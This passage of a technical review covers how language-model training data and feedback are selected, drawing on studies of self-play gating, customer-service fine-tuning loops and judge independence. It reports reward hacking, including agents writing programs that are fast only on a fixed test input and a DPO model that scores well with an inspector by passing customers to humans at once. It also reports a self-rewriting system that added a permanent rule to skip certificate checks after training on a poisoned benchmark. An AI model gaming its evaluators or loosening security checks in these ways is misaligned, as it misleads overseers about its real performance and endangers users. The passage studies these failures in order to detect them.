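| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One likely best and one likely worst answer | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Always the same large and small model, without a judge | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Policies trained on pairs chosen by either established rule did worse than policies trained on randomly chosen pairs. Double Thompson sampling finds two good answers, but DPO learns little from comparing them. Rules that selected for a large difference in quality did much better, and with 5,000 to 10,000 labels they produced better policies than random choice did with 60,000. The reduction in labels was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 to match the score from training on the whole original dataset.

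The method in the last row gave the best result for the policy without needing any verdicts. It simply assumed that an answer from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters was better than one from a model with 0.6 billion. A large part of the benefit of wide gaps therefore probably comes from the good and bad examples themselves. This fits the arithmetic, since a verdict that is 95% predictable carries at most 0.29 bit of information. However, the method without a judge was less robust. It produced by far the weakest reward model, and its policy results fell sharply with two alternatives to DPO.

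The right rule depends on how the developer will use the labels. Dwaracherla and colleagues wanted a reward model that could identify the best of many good answers from one model, and double Thompson sampling gathers evidence for that purpose. Training a policy with DPO requires contrast between the two answers in each pair. A general-purpose reward model probably needs training examples of poor answers as well as excellent ones, which may be why random pairs worked fairly well for it.

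If selection cuts the number of labels needed by a factor of g, it saves money as long as the extra computing per label costs less than (g − 1) times the price of a label. In the film-review task, selection saved a third of the labels, so g is 1.5 and the computing must cost less than half the price of a label. That is plausible when an expert supplies the labels but doubtful when a model does. If g is 1, as in most of the comparisons by Oh and colleagues, selection isn't worth its cost, however expensive the labels are.

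### Confident mistakes that never reach a person

The evidence on the blind spot comes from mathematics, where the outside information is a reference answer instead of a preference. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models on majority votes but could replace the vote with the true answer on 20% of the questions. They measured how much a true answer would change training by taking the distance between the list of all the rollouts' advantages under the vote and the same list under the true answer. With 16 rollouts, this distance can't exceed 8.

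Entropy here measures how widely the votes are spread. The table applies it to the exercise about the primes below 20, whose answer is 77.

| Final answers in 16 rollouts | Entropy of the votes | Distance between the advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Ten 78, four 77, two others | 1.42 bits | 7.5 |
| Ten 77, four 78, two others | 1.42 bits | 0 |
| Fifteen 78, one 77 | 0.34 bit | 8 |
| Sixteen 78 | 0 | 0 |

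A rule based on entropy would rank the first two rows equally, but only the first needs correcting. In the third row, the vote pushes the policy in exactly the wrong direction, yet the low entropy would put the question near the back of the queue. In the last row, the distance is zero because no rollout contains the true answer.

Calculating the distance requires the true answer, so Wang and colleagues used the true answers collected so far to train two small classifiers to estimate it. Their inputs are the spread of the votes, the lengths of the responses and the policy's internal activity. The first estimates whether the majority answer is right, and the second estimates how much a correction would change the update. The system trains on the votes it rates most reliable, requests true answers where they should matter most, and discards the other questions.

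The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3 base model, in billions of parameters.

| How the system chose 20% of questions for true answers | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No true answers | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| At random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Highest entropy of votes | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| Separate classifiers | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
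| True answers for all questions | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Selecting questions by entropy did about as well as choosing them at random, and neither reliably improved on using no true answers. The classifiers did much better, but part of their advantage came from keeping doubtful votes out of training. The other rules kept the majority answer for every question without a true one, and they improved when the researchers dropped those questions.

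For preferences, a developer could similarly let a separate model choose the comparisons. It should differ from the policy and its reward models, since models that share a misconception will all be confident in it. Even models from different companies make many of the same errors, so a separate selector reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The classifiers have a similar weakness because they learn from true answers only on the questions that the system selects. If they rate a type of mistake as reliable, it may never be selected and corrected.

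Choosing some of the comparisons at random avoids this dependence, because a confident mistake is then as likely to be selected as anything else. Random selection catches common mistakes more reliably than rare ones. If 500 of the 5,000 comparisons people judge are chosen at random, a mistake that affects 2% of comparisons will appear about ten times among them, while one that affects 0.1% has only a 39% chance of appearing at all. The random comparisons also give a fair estimate of how often the reward model agrees with people, which the others can't provide because the system chose them for their difficulty.

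User complaints can uncover rarer mistakes. A user who knows the answer may object to 78 even when every reward model approves of it, and the system can then send that answer and similar ones to paid raters. This way, the choice of what to check doesn't depend on the model's confidence. But users complain only about errors they notice, and they may welcome a wrong answer that agrees with them. The raters should therefore be people who didn't write the request, and they should also see some answers that nobody complained about.

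## Choosing which data enter training

Much training material needs no new human label. Web pages are already text, collections of mathematics problems have answer keys, and a self-play system writes its own tasks. A developer still has to choose which material to train on, and that choice can add outside information even if it supplies no answers. The amount of information depends on what the selection rule compares each example with.

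### Reducible holdout loss

A model's loss on an example is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label or text, as recorded in the data. An obvious rule is to train on the examples with the highest loss, since the model hasn't learned them yet. But mislabelled examples also have a high loss, and training on them does harm. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, proposed subtracting the loss of a second model, trained only on separate held-out data:

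score = loss of the current model − loss of the held-out model

The method starts from a different question: which example would most improve the current model's predictions on the held-out data if the model trained on it? Trying every candidate would take far too long. By Bayes' rule, however, an example helps to predict the held-out data exactly as much as the held-out data help to predict the example, and the difference between two losses approximates how much the held-out data help.

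Suppose a model is learning to label numbers as prime or not prime, and still counts 1 as a prime.

| Number and recorded label | Current model's probability and loss | Held-out model's probability and loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, prime | 0.95, loss 0.05 | 0.92, loss 0.08 | −0.03 |
| 9, prime (mislabelled) | 0.05, loss 3.00 | 0.04, loss 3.22 | −0.22 |
| 1, not prime | 0.20, loss 1.61 | 0.70, loss 0.36 | +1.25 |

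The model already classifies 7 as prime, so training on that example would reduce its loss very little. Both models have a high loss on the label for 9, because nothing in the held-out data supports it. Only the example about 1 scores high, because the held-out data show that the model could learn it. A rule based only on the current model's loss would have picked the mislabelled 9 first.

At each training step, Mindermann and colleagues drew a large random batch, scored each example, and trained on the top-scoring tenth. On CIFAR-10 images with 10% of the labels deliberately scrambled, the final accuracy was 91%, compared with 85% for random selection and 28% for selection by highest loss. On Clothing-1M, a million clothing pictures with unreliable labels from the web, the method took two passes through the data to match the best accuracy random selection reached in 50. Its final accuracy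 was 72%, compared with 70% for random selection. The held-out model was only 62% accurate, but it doesn't have to be good at the task as long as its loss is high on wrong labels.

This rule uses some information from outside the current model, namely the held-out labels, but the current model's loss is half of the score. For Clothing-1M, the held-out data were a tenth of the same collection, so the rule brought in no new source. In that case the rule can detect random labelling errors, which the rest of the data don't predict, but not an error that runs through the whole collection. If the held-out data also label 1 as a prime, the held-out model might give "not prime" a probability of 0.10. The score of the correct example then falls from +1.25 to −0.69, and the rule discards the example as noise.

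A fixed held-out model also goes out of date. In *BLADE*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) applied the rule to individual tokens of mathematical web text and found that the scores shrank towards zero or below as the current model caught up with its reference. They therefore make a new reference every 1,000 steps by copying the current model and briefly training the copy on validation data as well as the selected text. With refreshed references and three billion tokens, a 1.1-billion-parameter model averaged 29.7% on nine tests, mostly of mathematics, compared with 25.7% with a fixed reference and 14.7% with random tokens. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the figures were 54.4%, 52.5% and 42.8%.

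The validation data in that experiment were mathematics problems with solutions, much like the tests. When Wang and colleagues used general instructions as validation data and tested broad knowledge, the small model scored 51.9% with the refreshed reference and 49.6% with random tokens. The size of the gain seems to depend on how closely the validation data resemble the test. *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) uses no separate reference model. It puts held-out examples in the current model's prompt and measures how much they help. This keeps the reference up to date, but the score also depends on how well the model being trained uses those examples.

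### Filters trained on chosen texts

For the enormous web collections used in pretraining, developers often use a method that takes less compute. They pick a small set of texts they consider good, such as Wikipedia articles, books or popular explanations from Reddit, and train a classifier to distinguish these from ordinary web pages. The classifier then scores every page, and the developer keeps the top few per cent. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, list GPT-3, LLaMA and PaLM among the models whose developers filtered their data this way.

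An ideal classifier gives a page x the score

s(x) = p_chosen(x) / (p_chosen(x) + p_web(x))

where the two probabilities say how common such a page is among the chosen texts and on the web. Suppose plain factual articles make up 30% of both collections, while step-by-step explanations make up 10% of the chosen texts and 1% of the web. The articles score 0.5 and the explanations 0.91. A strict filter will keep the explanations and drop the articles, although the articles are three times as common among the texts that people chose.

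This explains an odd result from Nait Saada and colleagues, who trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose, but for most of the chosen sets, the models eventually got worse at predicting the chosen texts themselves. The filter was removing pages typical of the web more than finding pages typical of the chosen set. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the filter's measure of quality is closer to a measure of style or subject matter. They got the highest ARC-Easy accuracy by using ARC-Easy questions as the chosen set, which suggests that a good benchmark score can partly reflect a filter that selects for the benchmark.

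The choice of texts is outside information, but it covers a tiny part of the collection, and the classifier extends it to pages that nobody read. Some filters start from a language model's ratings instead of human choices. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) describes classifiers that learn to reproduce such a model's ratings of how educational a page is, for example those of Llama 3 70B. This signal is only as independent as the rating model is from the model being trained, so a model that rated its own training texts would get no outside signal from the ratings.

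### Selection by pass rate

In reinforcement learning with a verifier, the developer can choose problems by their pass rate p, the probability that the policy answers correctly. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, its variance is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = ½ and zero when the policy always succeeds or always fails.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show exactly how this variance enters the update. If k of G rollouts are correct, the update points from the wrong rollouts towards the right ones, and Group Relative Policy Optimization multiplies that difference by

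σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

Without the usual division by the standard deviation, the multiplier is σ², an estimate of p(1 − p). The rule therefore measures how strongly training on a problem can change the policy, but not whether what the policy learns helps on other problems.

| Pass rate | p(1 − p) | Chance that eight rollouts include right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or 95% | 0.048 | 34% |
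| 25% or 75% | 0.188 | 90% |
| 50% | 0.250 | 99% |

*ThinkPrior* (2026) calls the chance in the last column a problem's learnability. To estimate how much effort is wasted without selection, Bay and Yearick used the published pass rates of Llama 3.1 8B on 215,608 mathematics problems. With eight rollouts per problem, an expected 44% of the problems would produce no update. The model had failed all 64 recorded attempts on 4.0% of the problems and succeeded in all 64 on 7.2%.

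Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, sampled 16 answers per problem and trained only on problems with pass rates between 30% and 70%. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 30.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 26.3% without the filter, and a seven-billion-parameter model rose from 39.6% to 41.8%. Filters that removed only easy or only hard problems did slightly worse than no filter. Some of these differences are probably noise, because removing only the problems that the small model always failed lowered its average to 24.9%, even though such problems contribute nothing to the correctness signal.

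Bae and colleagues also present p(1 − p)/(2β²) as a lower bound on the KL divergence between the starting policy and the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β, but it is better read as an approximation for strong penalties. At p = ½, the formula gives 0.125 when β = 1, close to the exact divergence of 0.120, but 12.5 when β = 0.1, where the exact value is 4.3. At this weaker penalty, the divergence is larger for a problem with a 10% pass rate than for one with 50%. The argument from the size of the update is more reliable.

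Pass rates change as the policy learns. In the same experiments, choosing problems once, before training, gave 28.4% with another model's pass rates and 26.3% with the starting model's. Measuring the pass rate p during training is more accurate, but it uses rollouts that the filter then discards. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) therefore trains a separate model on recent verifier results to predict √(p(1 − p)) for each problem.

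Like reducible holdout loss, the pass rate depends partly on outside information, because a verifier marks the policy's attempts. If a majority vote among those attempts replaces the verifier, the pass rate comes entirely from the policy. In the exercise about the primes below 20, ten of 16 rollouts end in 78 and four in the correct 77, so the true pass rate is 25%. A majority vote would put it at 62.5%, rate the exercise as even more instructive, and reward the wrong answer.

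Even with a perfect verifier, a pass rate of 50% can mean either that the policy has partly learned a skill or that the correct answer is random. If a program prints 0 or 1 at random and the verifier reruns it to check each answer, training cannot move the pass rate away from 50%, so the rule will keep selecting that program. A self-play system that writes its own programs needs another way to exclude such tasks.

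### A gate before the training pool

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters which self-made tasks enter training. In their version of the Absolute Zero loop, Qwen3-4B-Base is both proposer and solver. The proposer writes Python programs and predicts each program's output, and the solver makes 16 attempts to predict it too.

The system has a data gate between the two roles, a test that a task must pass to enter the training pool. The gate here is the executor's check from Absolute Zero, which confirms that a program runs and gives the same output twice. With the gate off, every proposal that the system can parse enters the pool.

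Pu and colleagues varied the rewards separately from the gate. The solver's reward was either 1 for matching the executor's output or the share of the 16 rollouts that gave the same answer, which uses no ground truth. The proposer's reward rose as the solver succeeded less often, with success defined either as matching the executor's output or as matching the output the proposer claimed.

They repeated the experiment with a small artificial language that has 15 operations on whole numbers. An expression in this language always gives the same number or an error. The language can't have appeared in the model's earlier training. The table shows the accuracy for the seven combinations they ran.

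| Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Gate | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor's output | Executor's output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Executor's output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Proposer's claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Executor's output | Executor's output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Proposer's claim | Executor's output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
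| Executor's output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Proposer's claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

With the gate, the model learned the Python task under all four reward configurations. Even when neither role's reward used a true output, accuracy rose from 0.14 before training to 0.67, close to the 0.71 it reached when both rewards used true outputs. Without the gate, accuracy fell below 0.01 in all four configurations. Results followed the same pattern on two related tests, in which the model had to work out a program's input or write a program.

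### The gap between reward and accuracy

Pu and colleagues tracked the collapse by subtracting the solver's true accuracy from its average reward for agreement. In the primes exercise, the 16 rollouts would receive an average reward of 0.46 for agreement, while their true accuracy is 0.25, so the gap is 0.21. If all 16 rollouts later give 78 as the answer, the reward is 1, the accuracy is 0 and the gap reaches its maximum of 1.

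In the ungated Python runs with agreement rewards, the gap rose to almost 1 within about 200 steps. By then, nearly all of the solver's answers were unanimous but wrong. With the gate and the same rewards, the gap stayed small.

Agreement is probably safer on admitted tasks because they have a definite output, so sixteen rollouts can agree by tracing the program correctly. A program that doesn't run, or prints something different each time, has no definite output, and the rollouts can agree only through a shared habit, such as giving a stock answer. Pu and colleagues indeed report that the converged solver earned more reward on broken tasks than on clean ones.

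The ungated Python runs that rewarded true outputs failed for another reason. The proposer began to write programs whose output could vary from run to run, for example with the order in which Python lists the elements of a set. The answer key recorded only one of the possible outputs, so a solver that had understood the program could still lose its reward.

### Why a better-informed proposer did more harm

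Both ungated Python runs that rewarded the solver for agreement collapsed, but the one whose proposer had access to the executor's outputs collapsed faster. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They argue that a proposer with access to the truth writes clean, well-formed programs, and that rollouts converge more quickly on clean programs than on messy ones. But the solver gets the same reward whether they converge on a right or a wrong answer. The executor's outputs affected which questions the solver practised but not the reward for its answers, so they only sped up the convergence.

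This can't be the whole explanation, because the same two rewards led to 0.67 with the gate on, and gated tasks are even cleaner. The ungated pool must also have contained something, presumably the broken tasks, that pulled the agreement towards wrong answers. The evidence for the paradox is also fairly thin. Both Python runs ended near zero and differed only in speed. On the artificial language, the run with the better-informed proposer finished higher, at 0.38 against 0.18.

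### Leaks in the gate

Pu and colleagues next let a fixed share of the failing Python tasks through. They based the proposer's reward on its own claims and the solver's reward on agreement. A 5% leak raised the gap between reward and accuracy from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on new tasks of the same kind barely changed, falling from 0.674 to 0.668. Accuracy was still 0.651 with a 20% leak but fell to 0.004 with a 40% leak.

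A broader mixture of test tasks hid the collapse. At a 40% leak, the model scored 0.329 on the mixture, slightly above its 0.313 before training, and its score fell below 0.313 only when the leak reached 70%. A developer who watched only this average would have missed the model's complete failure on the task it was practising. The gap gave an earlier warning, but measuring it requires true outputs.

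The 40% figure is the share of failing tasks that get through. It shouldn't be taken as a general threshold, because the share of broken tasks in the pool also depends on how many proposals fail. A 40% leak makes 29% of the admitted tasks broken if half of the proposals fail, and 78% if nine in ten fail. The proposer also learns as the pool changes, so the share of broken tasks can grow during the run. Pu and colleagues think this feedback explains why the loop collapsed at a noise level that training on a fixed set of problems could withstand.

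In another run, they kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak. At step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 under a strict gate throughout. They infer that loosening the gate is harmful even after training has stabilised. Strangely, though, the late leak did much more damage than the same leak from the first step. Chance differences between runs may be large, which would make the exact thresholds uncertain.

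### Does the gate matter more than the reward?

Pu and colleagues conclude that what enters the pool matters more for stability than how the system rewards it. Their Python results support this, but the gate is an outside signal. Even in the run where both rewards were self-generated, an executor had checked that every program worked and gave a repeatable output. This check provides at most one bit per proposal and doesn't identify the right answer, but the model couldn't have supplied that bit reliably. The experiment therefore shows that outside information can work through the choice of tasks, but not that a model can safely reward itself without any outside information.

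Results from the artificial language limit the claim further. Of the four ungated runs, the two that rewarded true outputs finished at 0.50 and 0.58, about where the model started, while the two that rewarded agreement fell to 0.38 and 0.18. The source of the solver's reward therefore decided whether the model collapsed. Pu and colleagues reply that a language without ambiguous outputs itself acts as a gate. That is reasonable, but it narrows the claim to say that a truthful reward needs tasks with definite answers, which some environments guarantee without a filter.

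The gains from gating on the artificial language are also small. The test had only 150 problems, so chance can move a score by about four points up or down. The difference between 0.60 with the gate and 0.58 without it is well within that range, and even the rise from 0.53 to 0.61 might be due to chance. Only the drops under agreement rewards are large enough to be convincing.

### What filters leave out

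A strict gate keeps a loop stable but doesn't supply it with new problems. In the gated Python runs, accuracy rose quickly for about 160 steps while the proposer was adding fresh tasks. It then rose slowly until about step 440, as the solver practised old ones, and levelled off. By the end, fewer than 1% of proposals were entering the pool. Pu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difficulty of finding tasks at the right level for the solver. Letting some failed tasks into the pool didn't help, and the researchers suggest periodically adding problems from outside.

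The accepted tasks are also limited in kind. A program that simulates dice or reads the clock will almost always fail a test for repeatable output, however well written it is. The executor can't distinguish a good question about chance from a badly posed one. Over many rounds, training moves the proposer towards tasks that pass, just as repeated filtering moves a model towards the centre of what its verifier accepts.

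Selection by pass rate tends to drop the hardest problems, which may be the ones that would teach the model something new. Hard problems also need more rollouts. Bay and Yearick calculate that at a pass rate of 50%, 11 rollouts give on average 95% of the update that an unlimited number would give, while at 5% it takes 69. Training mainly on problems the model already solves about half the time may raise its score on a single attempt while narrowing its range. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models a policy as a mixture of strategies shared across problems and proves that, once the strategies have specialised, any update that raises average success on one attempt must lower success on some problem. The training itself causes this loss, but a filter that removes the affected problems makes it harder to notice.

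Selecting data by reducible holdout loss could favor or disfavor rare material. Mindermann and colleagues point out that the model learns common groups sooner, which leaves more loss to remove on rare ones, but that rare groups also have less weight in the held-out data. A held-out set that represents groups more evenly could correct this imbalance.

Quality filters can remove whole kinds of text. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) finds that the DCLM project's widely used filter probably favours well-written prose over computer code. Combining the filtered pages with code selected for variety gave the best overall result.

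Models trained with enough computing power may do better on unfiltered data. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and on five filtered versions of it. The strictest version kept 2.1% of the sample. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample eventually gave the lowest loss on three other text collections. Large models could even learn from pages with shuffled words. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions and showed no sign that this would change.

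The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which the models had to reread many times, so this comparison partly reflects the amount of data. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that for a full archive of 240 trillion tokens, training without a filter might become the best choice at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. By contrast, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) finds that in German, where less text is available, several passes over a small, high-quality selection consistently beat one pass over a larger, less filtered mixture. The two results may be compatible, because Mohri and colleagues also found that filtering gives better results until the model is large enough and has trained for long enough.

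## Combining the sources and checking that they stay independent

A company that retrains a chatbot on its own conversations may have customer ratings, records of what happened to each order, and far more conversations than anyone can read. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a training loop that uses all three at Keeta, a food-delivery service owned by the Chinese company Meituan.

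### A customer-service model that learns from its failures

Keeta used GPT-5.4 to answer customers in seven regions and wanted a cheaper model of its own. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model, on logged conversations from the existing system. They then improved it over five rounds, each with the following steps.

1. The current model answers part of the live traffic.
2. An external language model looks for failures, and a separate reviewer challenges its findings. Neither sees which model version wrote a conversation or what scores it received elsewhere.
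3. The external model works out the cause of each confirmed failure. Engineers repair broken tools and faulty instructions, and only the model's own errors become training data.
4. The external model finds the first wrong decision and writes the smallest correction that the facts available at that moment would justify. A verifier accepts or rejects the correction.
5. The model writes a new reply at that point. Training moves it towards a frozen copy of itself that has seen the diagnosis and the correction.
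6. The new version takes a test of 559 simulated conversations and serves customers alongside GPT-5.4. A person approves or refuses the release.

Suppose an order-status tool returned only "not picked up", and the model told the customer that the kitchen was still preparing the food. The correction removes that claim, but it must not add a delivery time that the company learned later, because that would teach the model to state things it couldn't know.

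For each token of the new reply, the loss is

max(0, Σ q(v) · log(q(v)/p(v)))

where p(v) is the probability that the model in training gives to token v, and q(v) is the frozen copy's probability. The sum runs over the 32 tokens that the copy considers most likely. Where the correction makes no difference, p and q are almost equal and the loss is close to zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues used a similar comparison to learn from user complaints, but there the model had to interpret the complaint itself.

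The final round used only 280 corrections. Ordinary fine-tuning on them broke the model, which began to call tools without stopping. DPO on the same corrections taught the model to pass customers to a human in the first turn. The inspector found faults in only 1.88% of the DPO model's conversations, since a conversation that ends at once leaves few decisions to get wrong. But the model passed just 15.1% of the simulated cases. The simulator counts a refund only if the model has executed it, so the model can't pass by promising one or leaving it to someone else. The two judges have different weaknesses, and the simulator caught a failure that the inspector had rewarded.

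Jiang and colleagues base release decisions on a score that averages simulation accuracy and 100 minus the failure rate. The last column of the table gives the share of satisfied customers minus GPT-5.4's share in the same period, in percentage points.

| Version | Simulation accuracy (%) | Failure rate (%) | Combined score | Satisfaction relative to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.80 | 4.60 | 96.10 | |
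| After fine-tuning | 93.00 | 6.42 | 93.29 | −4.57 |
| Round 1 | 93.12 | 4.35 | 94.39 | −8.02 |
| Round 2 | 94.58 | 4.72 | 94.93 | −4.87 |
| Round 3 | 95.30 | 4.47 | 95.42 | −3.13 |
| Round 4 | 95.17 | 4.11 | 95.53 | +0.34 |
| Round 5 | 94.10 | 1.97 | 96.07 | +1.73 |

In the first round, the combined score rose while the satisfaction gap widened from 4.6 to 8.0 points. Few customers leave ratings, so this may be chance, but the offline tests alone would have given no sign of a possible problem. The differences in the last two rounds aren't statistically significant, so the new model has caught up with GPT-5.4 in satisfaction, but nobody has shown that it is better. Replacing GPT-5.4 completely would cut the serving cost per order by 70.5%.

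The round 5 improvement comes entirely from the failure rate, with faulty conversations dropping from 23 to 11, while simulation accuracy fell by about six cases. The failure rate is the less independent measure because the inspection procedure that produces it also finds the failures used for training. The conversations used for measurement differ from those used for training, but the model may still have learned what this inspector flags. Jiang and colleagues warn that repeated optimisation against one judge can raise scores without improving the service, and they have not yet reported how well the inspector agrees with human annotators.

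If the inspector is a GPT model, it might also be biased towards the style of other GPT models. The trained model first learned from GPT-5.4's conversations, and GPT-5.6-Sol wrote the corrections. However, the inspector gave the first version a higher failure rate than the original Gemma model (5.59%), which is some evidence against a large bias.

### Four rounds without people

Shi, He and colleagues (2026), in *A-Evolve-Training*, built a system that ran without human involvement after setup. It trained a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model for an NVIDIA contest in which all entrants teach the same starting model to solve logic puzzles. In each round, eight identical agents began from the same human-checked code. One repeated the baseline to measure random variation, and the others each tried a different change to the data or the training. A collector agent summarised the results and fetched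 the contest's public leaderboard, and another agent then rewrote the search instructions for the next round.

| Round | Development score | Leaderboard score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 0.79 | 0.80 | −0.01 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 | +0.08 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 | +0.03 |

In round 3, the agents raised the development score, which came from the system's own test, by concentrating on equation puzzles. Accuracy on these puzzles had long been stuck at about 65% and rose to as much as 82%, but the leaderboard score hardly changed. When the agents gave the puzzles less weight, accuracy on them fell but the leaderboard score didn't. The system concluded that equations were no longer limiting the model. For round 4, it asked for changes that might lower the development score while raising the leaderboard score. The final model ranked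 eighth of about 4,000 entries, one point behind the best human entry.

Shi and colleagues regard the change of strategy as a discovery by the system, but they had already written the rule that made it possible. Instructions that the agents couldn't edit told them to trust the leaderboard over the development score and to treat a gap between the two as a warning. The agents did well to find the cause of the gap and a way round it. Without the leaderboard, they would have had no reason to doubt round 3, which had the best development score of the run.

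Shi and colleagues call the leaderboard score "held-out", but the system read it after every round and used it to choose its next experiments. The final 0.86 may therefore be slightly too high, and a one-point gain is small anyway. A score on puzzles that had never influenced the search would be better evidence. The result also comes from a single campaign that nobody has repeated.

### Testing a signal during training

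The most direct way to test a judge is on answers that people have labelled and that are never used in training. These have to include the current policy's answers, because a judge that was accurate last month may be unreliable on new ones, as Meta's reward model was. The labellers shouldn't see the judge's verdicts. The developer can then measure how often the judge passes right answers and how often it passes wrong ones. With 200 wrong answers, a measured pass rate of 20% is accurate to within about 5.5 points, so a rise to 35% would stand out, but a rise to 23% could easily be chance.

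An easier check is to plot the training reward against accuracy on an outside test. The two may use different scales, so a constant gap means little, but a growing one suggests that the policy is learning something that raises the reward without improving accuracy on the test. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that the scores used to accept updates can rise while outside correctness falls. The outside test also needs to keep pace with the tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that on a benchmark called SpecBench, the gap between visible and hidden tests in long programming jobs grows with the size of the job.

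The outside test should use different kinds of tasks from the training test, not just different questions. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) selects agents on one benchmark and then tests them on several others, including programming contests and weather forecasting. Another benchmark, in which agents write fast programs for graphics chips, checks for reward hacking. An agent can cheat by writing a program that is fast on the fixed test input but breaks or slows down on other inputs.

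To check whether the judge shares the policy's mistakes, the developer collects problems that the policy gets wrong. For each problem, the judge grades two wrong answers, the policy's most likely answer and another that is similarly plausible. Suppose the judge accepts 40 of the policy's 100 answers but only 20 of the 100 alternatives. The difference is about three standard errors, so the judge probably shares some of the policy's mistakes.

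Developers can also keep some judges out of the feedback loop. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent wrote benchmarks meant to be difficult for two Meta models, Muse Spark and Muse Glimmer. It used those models' scores to revise its tasks over ten rounds, but never saw the scores of a third model, NVIDIA's Nemotron. The hardest reported benchmark tested whether a model can tell if a rebuttal answers a reviewer's criticism. The two Meta models scored 43.5 and 51.2 on it, and Nemotron scored 39.1. The agent had therefore made tasks that were hard in general, not just ones that exploited weaknesses of the models it could observe.

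A judge outside the training loop is useful as an independent check only until its verdicts start to influence training. Once developers have changed the data or instructions several times in response to its verdicts, the judge is part of the loop. They can then use it as an ordinary training judge and bring in a new one for checking. Both judges should score the same set of old answers before the switch, because otherwise a drop in the score could mean either that the policy got worse or that the new judge is stricter. Replacing judges on a schedule limits how long a policy can adapt to one judge's quirks, but models from different companies make many of the same errors, so a new judge may share the old one's blind spots.

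Testing only the latest feedback can also miss damage from earlier rounds. Pu, Gao and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno with a system that rewrites its own instructions. Some tasks in a poisoned benchmark used security certificates that a program would normally reject. In response, the system added a permanent instruction to skip the certificate check, and its successors kept writing insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. The developer had to examine the successors' code to find the problem, because checking the clean benchmark would not have revealed it.

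### How reuse wears out a held-out test

Every independent test has a limited capacity to guide decisions. If a developer fixes M models in advance and tests them on n random items, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

√(ln(2M/δ) / (2n))

With probability at least 1 − δ, every model's test accuracy lies within this margin of its true accuracy. For 500 items and 95% confidence, the margin is 6.1 points for one model and 10.3 points for 1,000 models. Testing many models thus widens the margin only moderately, provided the developer chose them all before seeing any scores.

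Choosing later models by earlier scores breaks this guarantee. Suppose someone submits 101 sets of coin-flip answers to a test of 500 yes-or-no questions, reverses every set that scored below 50%, and then submits the majority answer to each question. This last entry will get about 64% on the test but 50% on new questions. The test score therefore overstates its accuracy by about 14 points, which is more than the margin for 1,000 fixed models, after only 102 submissions. This happens because each score gives a little information about the answer key, and the majority vote combines that information.

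Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use an established result to extend the guarantee to such cases. The M in the formula becomes the number of models that the developer could have ended up with, given every possible sequence of scores. After nine exact scores on 500 items, the tenth model could be any of 501⁹, and the margin grows to 24 points. If the test reports only whether each model beat the previous best, there are at most 256 possibilities and the margin is 9.6 points. (The first answer is always yes, which leaves eight that carry information.)

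These are worst cases, and real research usually does much better. Bertran and colleagues gave Claude-based research agents eight tasks, including image recognition and language modelling, and let them check their models against a validation set for up to several hundred iterations, seeing only scores. Performance on a separate hidden set followed the validation scores closely on all eight tasks. Agents that learned only whether they had beaten their best result did as well as, or slightly better than, those that saw exact scores.

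Bertran and colleagues think this is because good training strategies are simple to describe. They had a model summarise each improved strategy in at most 32 tokens and gave the summary to a new agent that had the training data but not the validation set. In 38 of 41 cases, the new agent came within 5% of the original result or beat it. A recipe of a few standard choices can't contain much information about individual test items, whereas the coin-flip trick depends on a long list of them.

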